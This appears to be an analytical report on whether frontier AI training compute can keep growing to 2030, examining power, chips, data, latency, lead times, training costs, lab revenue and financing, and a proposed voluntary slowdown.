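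The most detailed projection is Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), which examined power, chips, data and latency (delays that adding chips cannot remove). Epoch AI assumed that a training run would last two to nine months and that one company could get only 10% to 40% of the available chips or AI data-centre power. It concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, would probably be possible by 2030.

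The table gives the range for each limit. It measures chips in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total speed.

| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
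| Latency | not a quantity | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first and chips second, though the two ranges overlap almost completely.

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the end of 2030 would fall short of the present trend. Reaching it from Grok 4 would require training compute to grow only 3.0 times a year. If growth continued at 5 times a year, the largest run would reach about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which is above the top of the range for power.

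Most of these estimates, and most of the later figures used to check them, come from Epoch AI, so an error in its databases could affect both.

### Power

An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts, but it takes about 1,700 watts to run once the data centre adds networking, CPUs and cooling. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model that took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on 16,000 H100s, so it needed about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long:

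27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 GW

A single 5 GW data centre campus seemed possible by 2030, partly because OpenAI and Microsoft were reportedly planning one. The largest industrial users of power, such as aluminium smelters, take about 1 GW. In Northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the United States, nearly 300 of them shared about 5 GW in 2024.

A developer could also spread the run over several sites. US data centres had a capacity of about 40 GW, and growth of 15% a year would bring that to around 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would take about 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company had a third of this and put 80% of its share into one run, the run would get:

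30 GW × 0.33 × 0.8 ≈ 8 GW

This estimate is fragile because the power left for AI is the difference between two large numbers. If total capacity grew by 12% a year instead of 15%, the same calculation would give about 5 GW.

The network between sites looks like less of a problem. Even with data centres at opposite ends of the country, signal travel time would add only about a tenth of a second to each update. Epoch AI estimated that achievable connections would support training runs of 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

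Developers could afford new power stations, since a gas plant costs roughly $900 to $2,500 per kilowatt, depending on whether it captures its carbon, while the H100s that use a kilowatt cost about $17,000. Time is the harder problem. Companies can build gas and solar plants in under two years, but a new transformer can take two years to arrive, connecting a plant to the US grid takes five years on average, and a transmission line takes about ten. The projection therefore includes no more power than utilities and independent analysts already forecast.

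### Chips and memory

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100 equivalents. If one developer could get a fifth of the world's supply, manufacturers would have to make about 100 million in total. The central projection was that 100 million would be available for a single run alone, allowing it to reach 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

The shortages in chip production were in high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy, and in advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. Memory makers had sold nearly all their output until 2026. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, planned to more than double its packaging capacity during 2024 and then increase it by 60% a year through 2026. Silicon wafers, on which chips are made, were not in short supply. The two million Nvidia H100s expected in 2024 would use only about 5% of the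 capacity of one generation of TSMC's production lines.

From these plans, Epoch AI projected that the output of AI chips would grow by 30% to 100% a year. If each chip also becomes 1.41 times faster every year, total computing power grows by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8 a year. Actual growth has been near the top of that range. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Memory and packaging may have held growth back, but no more than the projection allowed for.

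### Latency

In each training update, every layer adds a small delay that more chips can't remove, and the updates have to happen one after another. The shortest possible training time is therefore:

training time ≥ (tokens ÷ tokens per update) × layers × delay per layer

Epoch AI found that with 60 million tokens per update, the largest batch that GPT-4 reportedly used, the largest model that could be trained in nine months would have about 700 trillion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would need 1.4 × 10¹⁶ tokens and 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Training would take about 230 million updates, so each could last no more than a tenth of a second. At 120 microseconds per layer, that leaves time for about 840 layers, roughly the number the model would have under Epoch AI's assumption that layers grow with the cube root of model size.

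That delay applies to chips inside one server. Sending results between servers raises it to around 400 microseconds, which cuts the largest possible run to about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Larger batches would raise the limit again but make training somewhat less efficient. Even the low end of the final range is 15 times the projected run for 2030, so other limits should matter sooner.

### A thousandfold increase by 2030

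Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned, extends recent growth to 2030 and then examines whether anything would prevent it. On current trends, the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025, which is growth of 4.0 times a year (1,000^(1/5)). If Grok 4 is the starting point, they would use about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The report finds no convincing reason why growth would have to stop before 2030, provided that investment continues.

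The report projects that the world's installed AI computing capacity will grow by a factor of only 2.3 a year, while the compute used in training runs grows by a factor of 4 to 5. Training compute can grow faster than capacity for a while because a frontier run in 2025 used only about 2.5% of the installed total.

But the share can't rise for long. If runs stop getting longer and training compute grows 5 times a year, the largest run's share of the world's capacity will grow about 2.2 times a year (5 ÷ 2.3). It would pass a quarter after three years and reach 100% in less than five. If runs instead keep getting 1.4 times longer each year, the share would take more than five years to reach a quarter. How soon chips run short therefore depends heavily on how long developers are willing to train.

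### Why training runs can't keep getting longer

Training runs for frontier language models have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. If the trend continues, runs will reach that length around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

A developer that starts training a model early has to use older technology. A company that wants a model ready by a fixed date can start now with today's chips and training methods, or wait and start with better ones. Epoch AI estimates that each year, better methods make a given amount of compute about 3 times as effective, and chips deliver 1.35 times as much speed per dollar. Together, these gains mean that the same money achieves about 4.05 times as much for each year the company waits.

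A simple formula shows the trade-off. If a run lasts L years and has to finish on a fixed date, what it achieves is proportional to:

L × 4.05^(−L)

The first term rises because a longer run does more work. The second falls because a longer run has to start earlier. The product is highest when

L = 1 ÷ ln 4.05 ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

which matches the central estimate.

This is a soft limit, since by the same formula a 12-month run achieves 94% as much as one of the ideal length, and an 18-month run achieves 70%. The ideal length depends heavily on how fast training methods improve, which is hard to measure. If they improve by a factor of 2 each year instead of 3, the ideal length rises to about 12 months, and with a factor of 6 it falls below 6 months. If only the chips improved, it would be more than three years. The formula also assumes that a developer can't adopt better methods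 partway through a run.

If training time stops growing, only the growth in chip speed and in the number of chips remains. At the rates since 2018, that comes to:

1.41 × 1.69 ≈ 2.4 times a year

Over five years, this gives an 80-fold increase in compute, compared with about 3,100-fold at 5 times a year.

The figure of 2.4 may be too low for the largest language models. Their training compute has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020 and their training time by a factor of 1.4, so other factors must have contributed growth of about 3.6 times a year. The two estimates cover different models and periods, and the true growth rate without longer runs probably lies between them. To sustain fivefold annual growth in compute, developers would have to use about 3.5 times as many chips each year as the year before, roughly double the rate of increase since 2018.

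### Lead times

Suppliers that can provide enough chips and power may still take a long time to do so. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI argued that the larger the investment, the longer the delay between planning a model and releasing it, because each increase in scale requires something that takes longer to build.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
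| Its own GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| An upgraded chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| A new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Longer lead times slow growth because investors are unlikely to commit hundreds of billions of dollars at once. They are more likely to pay for a tenfold increase, see how much revenue the resulting models bring in, and then decide whether to pay for another. If each round takes longer than the last, spending grows more slowly even when every round succeeds.

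The essay's best estimate is that each tenfold increase adds about a year of lead time. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and the amount was growing about 2.2 times a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Allowing for lead times, it would get there around 2035, with average growth of about 1.5 times a year.

The size of this effect is very uncertain. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was normal, and by the essay's own estimate each tenfold increase might add as little as four months. Investors may also learn to predict a model's revenue before its release.

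More importantly for training compute, the argument applies to a company's total compute, and a training run uses only part of that. Epoch AI points out that developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold each year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share. This would hide a slowdown until 2026 or 2027, but leave less compute for experiments and for serving users.

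Spending hasn't slowed yet. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing even faster, quadrupling each year. These figures are evidence against an early slowdown but only weak evidence against a later one, because the longest lead times apply to investments several times larger.

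### Why mixtures of experts may need more data

The limit on data depends on the kind of model. Adapting the rule of six, if a developer trains on D tokens and uses r tokens per active parameter, the training compute is:

C = 6 × D² ÷ r

Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of unique text, about 30 times as many as the largest known training sets in 2024. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a training run of about 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Images and video could add about 400 trillion more tokens, counting each image or second of video as 22 tokens.

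The top of the projected range, 20 quadrillion tokens, depends on generous assumptions. The web would have to hold 2 quadrillion tokens of text and 4 quadrillion of images and video, and both would have to double by 2030. The developer would then discard 80% as low quality and train on the rest ten times.

All this assumes 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that comes from dense models. Mixtures of experts do best with more data. In experiments published in early 2025, the best ratio of tokens to active parameters was about 3 times that of a dense model when the model used 1/8 of its parameters for each token, and about 6 times when it used 1/32. One likely reason is that each expert processes only a small share of the tokens. Meta found that about 40 tokens per parameter was best for Llama 3, perhaps because the average quality of text falls as a dataset grows. Combining the two findings gives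 40 × 6 = 240 tokens per active parameter for a model that uses 1/32 of its parameters.

Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters but uses only about 1/32 of them, or 32.6 billion, for each token. It would need only 0.65 trillion training tokens at 20 per active parameter, and 7.8 trillion at 240. Developers already have that much text, since Alibaba and Meta disclosed training sets of 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens in 2025, but finding enough for larger runs is difficult.

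| Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens needed at 20 per active parameter | Tokens needed at 240 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 × 10²⁷ (the trend for December 2026) | 130 trillion | 440 trillion |
| 2 × 10²⁹ (the projection for 2030) | 820 trillion | 2,800 trillion |

With a ratio of 240, a given amount of data supports only a twelfth as much compute. This lowers the data limit from between 6 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³² FLOP to between 5 × 10²⁷ and 1.7 × 10³¹ FLOP. The lower end of the new range is below the lower end of every other limit's range and about level with the present trend.

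That is a pessimistic reading. The ratio of 240 comes from multiplying two results from different experiments and extending them to much larger models. It is also an optimum rather than a requirement, so a developer short of data can use more of the model's parameters for each token or accept a slightly worse model for the same compute.

Developers can also train on the same text more than once. In 2023 experiments, repeating data up to about five times worked nearly as well as having five times as much new data, and up to 15 repetitions still helped somewhat. Training on 440 trillion tokens would take 11 passes through a 40-trillion-token dataset, which is within that range. Training on 2,800 trillion would take 70 passes, far outside it, unless developers first collected much more text. The experiments used datasets of less than a trillion tokens. Much larger ones may already contain the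 same facts many times in different words, which would make repetition less useful.

Synthetic data, which a model writes for training, could greatly increase the supply. It works best where checking an answer is easier than producing one. For example, a model can write many solutions to a coding problem, and developers can keep only those that pass the tests. Epoch AI estimated that producing good synthetic data for a new model might take about as much compute as training it. That would double the total compute needed, which is only about five months of growth at a rate of 5 times a year. But models that train on too much of other models' output can get worse, and the projection left synthetic data out because the evidence was mixed.

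Reinforcement learning also reduces the need for text, since people have to supply only problems and a way to check the answers. *AI in 2030* argues that training compute could therefore keep growing even if the supply of human-written data grew much more slowly.

How far reinforcement learning can improve models is disputed. In 2025, researchers compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving each multiple attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with a few attempts, but the original models overtook them between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test. Reinforcement learning seemed mostly to make the models more reliable at things they could already do. But the researchers trained them for only 150 to 450 steps, so the results are weak evidence of what much longer training can achieve.

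### Growth in data centres and world capacity by 2026

Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, newly sold capacity doubles every nine months, and total capacity grew 2.6 times in a year.

| Measure | Doubling time | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest language models | 5.2 months | 5 |
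| OpenAI's total compute, 2023–2025 | about 6 months | about 4 |
| Largest single data centre | 7 months | 3.3 |
| World AI capacity, latest year | about 9 months | 2.6 |
| New AI capacity sold each quarter | 9 months | 2.5 |

Every measure of supply is growing more slowly than training compute. The growth rate for the largest data centre is the least certain, because it is based on only ten data centres, each the largest of its time. When Epoch AI simulated errors in its estimates, the rate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year.

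Growth in world capacity may also be slowing. Epoch AI earlier estimated that total capacity had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, but that period includes 2023, when sales of new capacity grew about sixfold after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

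Power has not stopped the largest sites so far. The 2024 projection was for campuses of 1 to 5 GW by 2030, and the Amazon data centre that Anthropic uses at New Carlisle, Indiana, already has about 1.1 GW, according to Epoch AI. Keeping up this pace of growth would be much harder. The chips counted in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* would draw more than 10 GW, excluding cooling and other equipment. If world computing capacity grows by a factor of 2.5 a year and chips become 1.4 times as efficient each year, the chips' power use grows by a factor of 1.8 a year. After five years, the chips alone would need about 180 GW, more than a third of the average output of all US power stations in 2023.

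The largest data centre is now Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected it to reach 1.1 million H100 equivalents in July. If one run used all of it for nine months, with 16-bit arithmetic and 33% utilization, the compute would be:

1.1 × 10⁶ chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.33 × 270 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 8.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP

A run that started in July 2026 would finish in April 2027, when the trend of fivefold growth a year would reach 8.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A single site could therefore just keep up with the trend, but only if its owner used it for nothing else, and Anthropic already rents part of Colossus 2.

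After that, single sites fall behind the trend. Epoch AI expects no data centre to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion should have about 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028, growth of only 2.2 times a year from Colossus 2. A nine-month run there would reach about 2.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP in October 2028, less than a third of the trend value of 9.3 × 10²⁸. Using 8-bit arithmetic throughout could double this. The rest would have to come from training across several sites, which Google has already done with Gemini 2.5.

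Developers can also take a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15% to 20% of operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while world capacity triples, their share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. But world capacity has recently grown more slowly than that. If it grows 2.5 times a year, they would reach 80% in about three years, by the end of 2028. After that, their compute could grow little faster than the world's.

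The hourly cost of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI thinks demand from OpenAI and Anthropic is the most likely cause.

The remaining option is for a company to put more of its own chips into one run. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. GPT-6 Astra used about 15% of that total, or roughly 100,000 Blackwell chips, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. A run using all of OpenAI's chips would have nearly seven times as much hardware, but the company could make that increase only once, and it would leave no chips for users or experiments.

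## Company finances and decisions: who pays for further growth

A company that has already put all its chips to work must buy or rent more, so further growth depends on money as well as supply. The spending required follows from a division:

growth in spending = growth in training compute ÷ growth in compute per dollar

The training compute of the largest language models grows by a factor of 5 each year, while the chip performance a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.49. To sustain this growth in compute, spending on training has to grow by a factor of about 3.4 each year (5 ÷ 1.49). If companies only doubled their spending each year, compute would grow by a factor of 3.0 a year, and if they kept spending constant, it would grow by a factor of 1.49.

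### What a training run costs

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of training 45 models released from October 2015 to the end of 2023. Each was among the ten models trained with the most compute at the time of its release. Because developers can reuse chips after a training run, the researchers counted only the value that each model's hardware lost during training. They assumed that hardware loses about 28% of its value each year, because newer chips do the same work for less money.

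They put the purchase price of GPT-4's hardware at $800 million. Suppose the chips were two years old and the run took 95 days. At the start of training, the hardware was worth:

$800 million × 0.72² ≈ $420 million

A loss of 28% over a year corresponds to a continuous rate of 0.32 a year, so the run used up:

$420 million × 0.32 × (95 ÷ 365) ≈ $35 million

The published estimate is $40 million, including a small amount for electricity. OpenAI or its cloud provider still needed the $800 million up front, and that larger sum keeps most organisations out.

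By this method, the cost of frontier models grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimates based on cloud rental prices were roughly twice as high but grew at a similar rate, by a factor of 2.6 a year. The trend is more reliable than any single estimate, which could be wrong by a factor of three to four for models trained on GPUs and five for models trained on TPUs.

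Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of experiments and research staff for GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. Hardware made up 47% to 65% of the total, staff 29% to 49% and energy only 2% to 6%. The staff figure is rough, because the researchers inferred it from lists of contributors and typical pay at technology companies. If pay in shares and options is left out, staff made up 22% to 33% of the total. The small percentage for energy is another sign that the time needed to supply power is a bigger constraint than its cost.

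### Why the estimate rose to 3.5 times a year

Epoch AI now estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year. It doesn't explain why this is higher than its earlier estimate of 2.4, but two differences could account for nearly all of the increase.

Cottier and colleagues valued Google's TPUs at their estimated production cost but GPUs at their selling price. This helps explain why their cost estimate was lower for Gemini Ultra ($30 million) than for GPT-4 ($40 million), even though Gemini Ultra used more compute. Leaving out models trained on TPUs raised the estimated growth in training costs from 2.4 to 2.9 times a year.

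The other is the choice of models. The older estimate covers frontier models of all kinds, whose compute has grown about 4.2 times a year since 2018, while the current rate of 5 times a year applies to language models since 2020. Adjusting for both gives:

2.9 × (5 ÷ 4.2) ≈ 3.5 times a year

The exact match is partly luck, since the periods differ, but it suggests that costs didn't suddenly start growing faster.

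Cottier and colleagues projected that if costs kept growing 2.4 times a year, the largest run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. GPT-6 Astra allows a rough check. If OpenAI trained it on 100,000 Blackwell chips for 100 days, the run used the equivalent of about 600 million H100 hours. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that a chip with the H100's peak speed rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, which would put the rental cost at $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion. The hardware would lose about half that much in value, or $0.45 billion to $0.9 billion. Starting from GPT-4, growth of 2.4 times a year gives $0.86 billion for September 2026, and growth of 3.5 times a year gives $3.2 billion. On these assumptions, Astra fits the older rate of 2.4 better, although a longer run would change the result.

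### The 2022 forecast of unaffordable models

In *AI and Compute* (2022), Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of CSET asked how long anyone could afford the trend OpenAI described in 2018, in which training compute doubled every 3.4 months. They used Google's prices for renting TPUs and assumed that the chips always ran at full speed, to avoid exaggerating the cost. They estimated that a model on the trend at the end of 2021 would have cost about $450 million to train. They then compared the cost of later models with that of other large projects.

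| Benchmark | Cost | Date the trend would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| One year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's economy | about $450 billion | October 2024 |
| US gross domestic product (GDP) | whole economy | June 2026 |

Cheaper chips would hardly have prolonged the trend. Each time the price halves, the same budget buys twice as much compute, but the trend would use up that gain in 3.4 months. If compute per dollar had doubled every two years, the last date would have moved only to May 2027. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and that it might already have broken.

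They were right that the trend would not last. If it had continued to 2025, the largest training run would have used about 51,000 times as much compute as the largest known run did. At the prices they used, Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $2.6 billion, less than the first benchmark in the table. They were less accurate about what would follow. They expected AI developers to rely more on better algorithms and specialised applications, and thought that traffic between chips was probably the main obstacle to larger models. Developers did improve their algorithms, but they also kept multiplying training compute by 4 to 5 each year.

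Even at today's slower rate, cost growth would still reach a limit under the same test. If the largest run costs $1 billion in late 2026 and costs grow 3.5 times a year, a single run would cost as much as Apollo did, as a share of the US economy, by early 2032, and as much as the whole economy produces in a year by about the end of 2034.

### Revenue against the cost of compute

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue reached $105 billion a year by August 2026, with just over $40 billion from OpenAI and about $65 billion from Anthropic. Their combined revenue was $30 billion a year at the start of 2026, so it grew 3.5-fold in about eight months, after growing 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025.

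These are run rates, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, and many come from press reports. The companies also count cloud sales differently. When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the part it receives from the cloud provider. This makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI than it would under a common standard.

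Anthropic's figures became easier to check when it prepared to go public. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate, which supports the press figure. The table combines that report with half-year results from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) and the latest compute spending from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

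| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.3 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | nearly $10 billion |
| Compute as a share of revenue | 201% | 55% | up to 59% |
| Operating loss | $2.1 billion | $0.69 billion | $0.57 billion |

In 2025 Anthropic spent two dollars on compute for every dollar of revenue. A year later it spent a little over half a dollar, and in the second quarter of 2026 it made its first operating profit. Its net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but most of that came from loans that investors can exchange for shares. Those loans became more valuable as Anthropic did, and accounting rules required the company to record the increase as a loss. The net loss is therefore a poor measure of whether Anthropic can pay its bills.

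Revenue growth has slowed, however, from about 150% between the first and second quarters to 47% between the second and third. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still grow 4.7-fold a year, slightly faster than Anthropic's compute spending, which is growing fourfold a year. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for the company's coding tools is close to saturation. In that case, Anthropic could struggle to pay for the compute it has already ordered.

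Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, of which $70 billion falls due within 12 months. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. In November it received about $79 billion from the share sale and, according to The Tech Portal, another $26 billion from a private sale to six companies. These sums total $237 billion, more than three times the next year's commitments but only about a quarter of all of them. Anthropic will have to pay most of the rest from future revenue or new borrowing. The six companies include Nvidia, Broadcom and Google's parent, Alphabet. All three profit when AI developers use more chips, so their investment is weaker evidence of confidence than the same amount from outsiders.

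### Who pays before the revenue arrives

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so cloud companies usually buy the chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies reached $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $141 billion the quarter before, and projects that it will exceed $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI expects AI investment by all buyers to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026. That is about 3% of US GDP, compared with 2.2% for the Apollo program, but it covers AI hardware worldwide, while Apollo was a single project.

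The cloud companies' investment has grown by about 70% a year. If each dollar buys 1.49 times as much performance, computing power should grow by a factor of:

1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5 a year

For AI capacity to grow faster than it has so far, the cloud companies would have to increase their spending faster, and they are running out of spare cash. In June, Epoch AI calculated that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Once it does, they have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares.

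Lenders have been willing so far. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a construction programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. The largest deal financed more than 1 GW of TPUs, and works as follows:

1. Investors commit $34.5 billion to a company created only for this deal.
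2. That company buys the TPUs in stages and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
3. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the TPUs. It then covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion.

Broadcom helps Google make TPUs, so its gain from the sale gives it a reason to accept the risk of guaranteeing the debt. Most of the debt it guarantees pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion it does not guarantee pays 8.5%. At the higher rate, the $24 billion that pays 5.75% would cost another $660 million a year. The guarantee accounts for only part of that difference, because the guaranteed debt also has first claim on the money if the deal fails. A similar arrangement, with Google as guarantor, supports $15.2 billion of loans for five data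 centres.

Hutcheson concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. That seems right for Anthropic's present plans, but only 13% of the TPU debt relied solely on Anthropic and the resale value of the chips. Broadcom and two investment firms want to extend the scheme to more than 20 GW by 2028. At the same cost per gigawatt, that would take almost $700 billion, and suppliers would have to guarantee nearly $600 billion of it unless lenders accepted much more risk.

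After these loans, share prices fell sharply worldwide in October as investors began to doubt that AI data centres would earn enough to justify the debt, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026). Anthropic still sold its shares for more than it had first planned. They closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, while US share indexes were at seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). Investors evidently see Anthropic, the company with the fastest-growing revenue, differently from the rest of the industry.

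### How companies divide their compute

Only a small part of this money pays for the training runs that surveys measure. Denain and Wu compared the cost of three companies' final training runs with their total spending on compute for research and development. Two of the companies, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

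| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | second half of 2024 to first half of 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. To find the cost of the final runs, Denain and Wu converted each model's estimated training compute into chip-hours and multiplied by a rental price. They compared spending in each period with models released about three months later. The result for MiniMax depends heavily on one video model, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Excluding its video models, MiniMax's share is about 12%, close to the other two.

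Companies behind the frontier may need fewer experiments, since they can copy what has worked for others. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle it.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to run models for customers and the other half for research and development. If final training runs still took about a tenth of the research and development half, they used about 5% of the company's compute.

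OpenAI could therefore make its training runs larger for a while without buying more chips. Raising the share of its compute used for final training runs from 5% to 20% would increase training compute fourfold, slightly less than a year's growth at 5 times a year. Using the entire half now devoted to research would increase it tenfold, equal to about 17 months of growth. Also using the chips that serve customers would reduce the revenue that pays for them.

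### How long one company can outgrow the world

A company can also take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, when the equivalent of 12 to 16 million H100s was in use. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then, but cloud companies need months to install new chips.

For a company whose compute grows faster than the world's, the time until its share reaches a ceiling is:

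years = ln(ceiling ÷ starting share) ÷ ln(company's growth ÷ world's growth)

Suppose that OpenAI starts with 12.5% at the end of 2025 and could at most obtain 40%, the highest share that Epoch AI allowed one company in its 2024 projection. If its compute grows 4 times a year and the world's 2.5 times, it reaches the ceiling after:

ln(40 ÷ 12.5) ÷ ln(4 ÷ 2.5) ≈ 2.5 years

| OpenAI's growth per year | World's growth per year | Ceiling | Years | Date |
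|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3 times | 40% | 4.0 | end of 2029 |
| 4 times | 2.5 times | 40% | 2.5 | mid-2028 |
| 3 times | 2.5 times | 40% | 6.4 | spring 2032 |
| 4 times | 2.5 times | 25% | 1.5 | mid-2027 |

A ceiling of 40% is probably too high. Anthropic is growing even faster than OpenAI, and if both reached 40%, a fifth of the world's compute would be left for everyone else. That includes Google and Meta, which together own about a third of it now. With a ceiling of 25%, OpenAI would have to slow down in 2027, unless its orders led manufacturers to expand faster.

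As of 2025, OpenAI's plans pointed to a similar date. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) converted the company's reported spending forecasts into compute and found that growth would continue at about its past rate until 2028 and then slow. In their model, because of this slowdown, AI systems that succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person a month would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. The model assumes that training methods improve only as fast as companies add compute for experiments, so the delay would be shorter if AI systems began to do much of the research themselves.

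### Slowing down by choice

Companies could also choose to train more slowly than they can afford to. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay of 12 September 2026. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers used the time to make AI safer (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

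If the largest training run grows fivefold each year, a one-year delay would leave it at one-fifth of the size it would otherwise have been at any later date, and a two-year delay would leave it at one twenty-fifth. But chip factories would keep producing during a pause, so a company that stopped training for a year would then have more and better chips and could make up much of the difference in its next run. A pause therefore slows growth permanently only if companies also buy fewer chips or agree to limit the size of later runs.

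Amodei repeated the commitment on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* (2026) quotes him promising to take as long as necessary over training and release: "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." Anthropic's voting rules make the promise more credible than at most listed companies. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors, so outside shareholders can't force the company to speed up.

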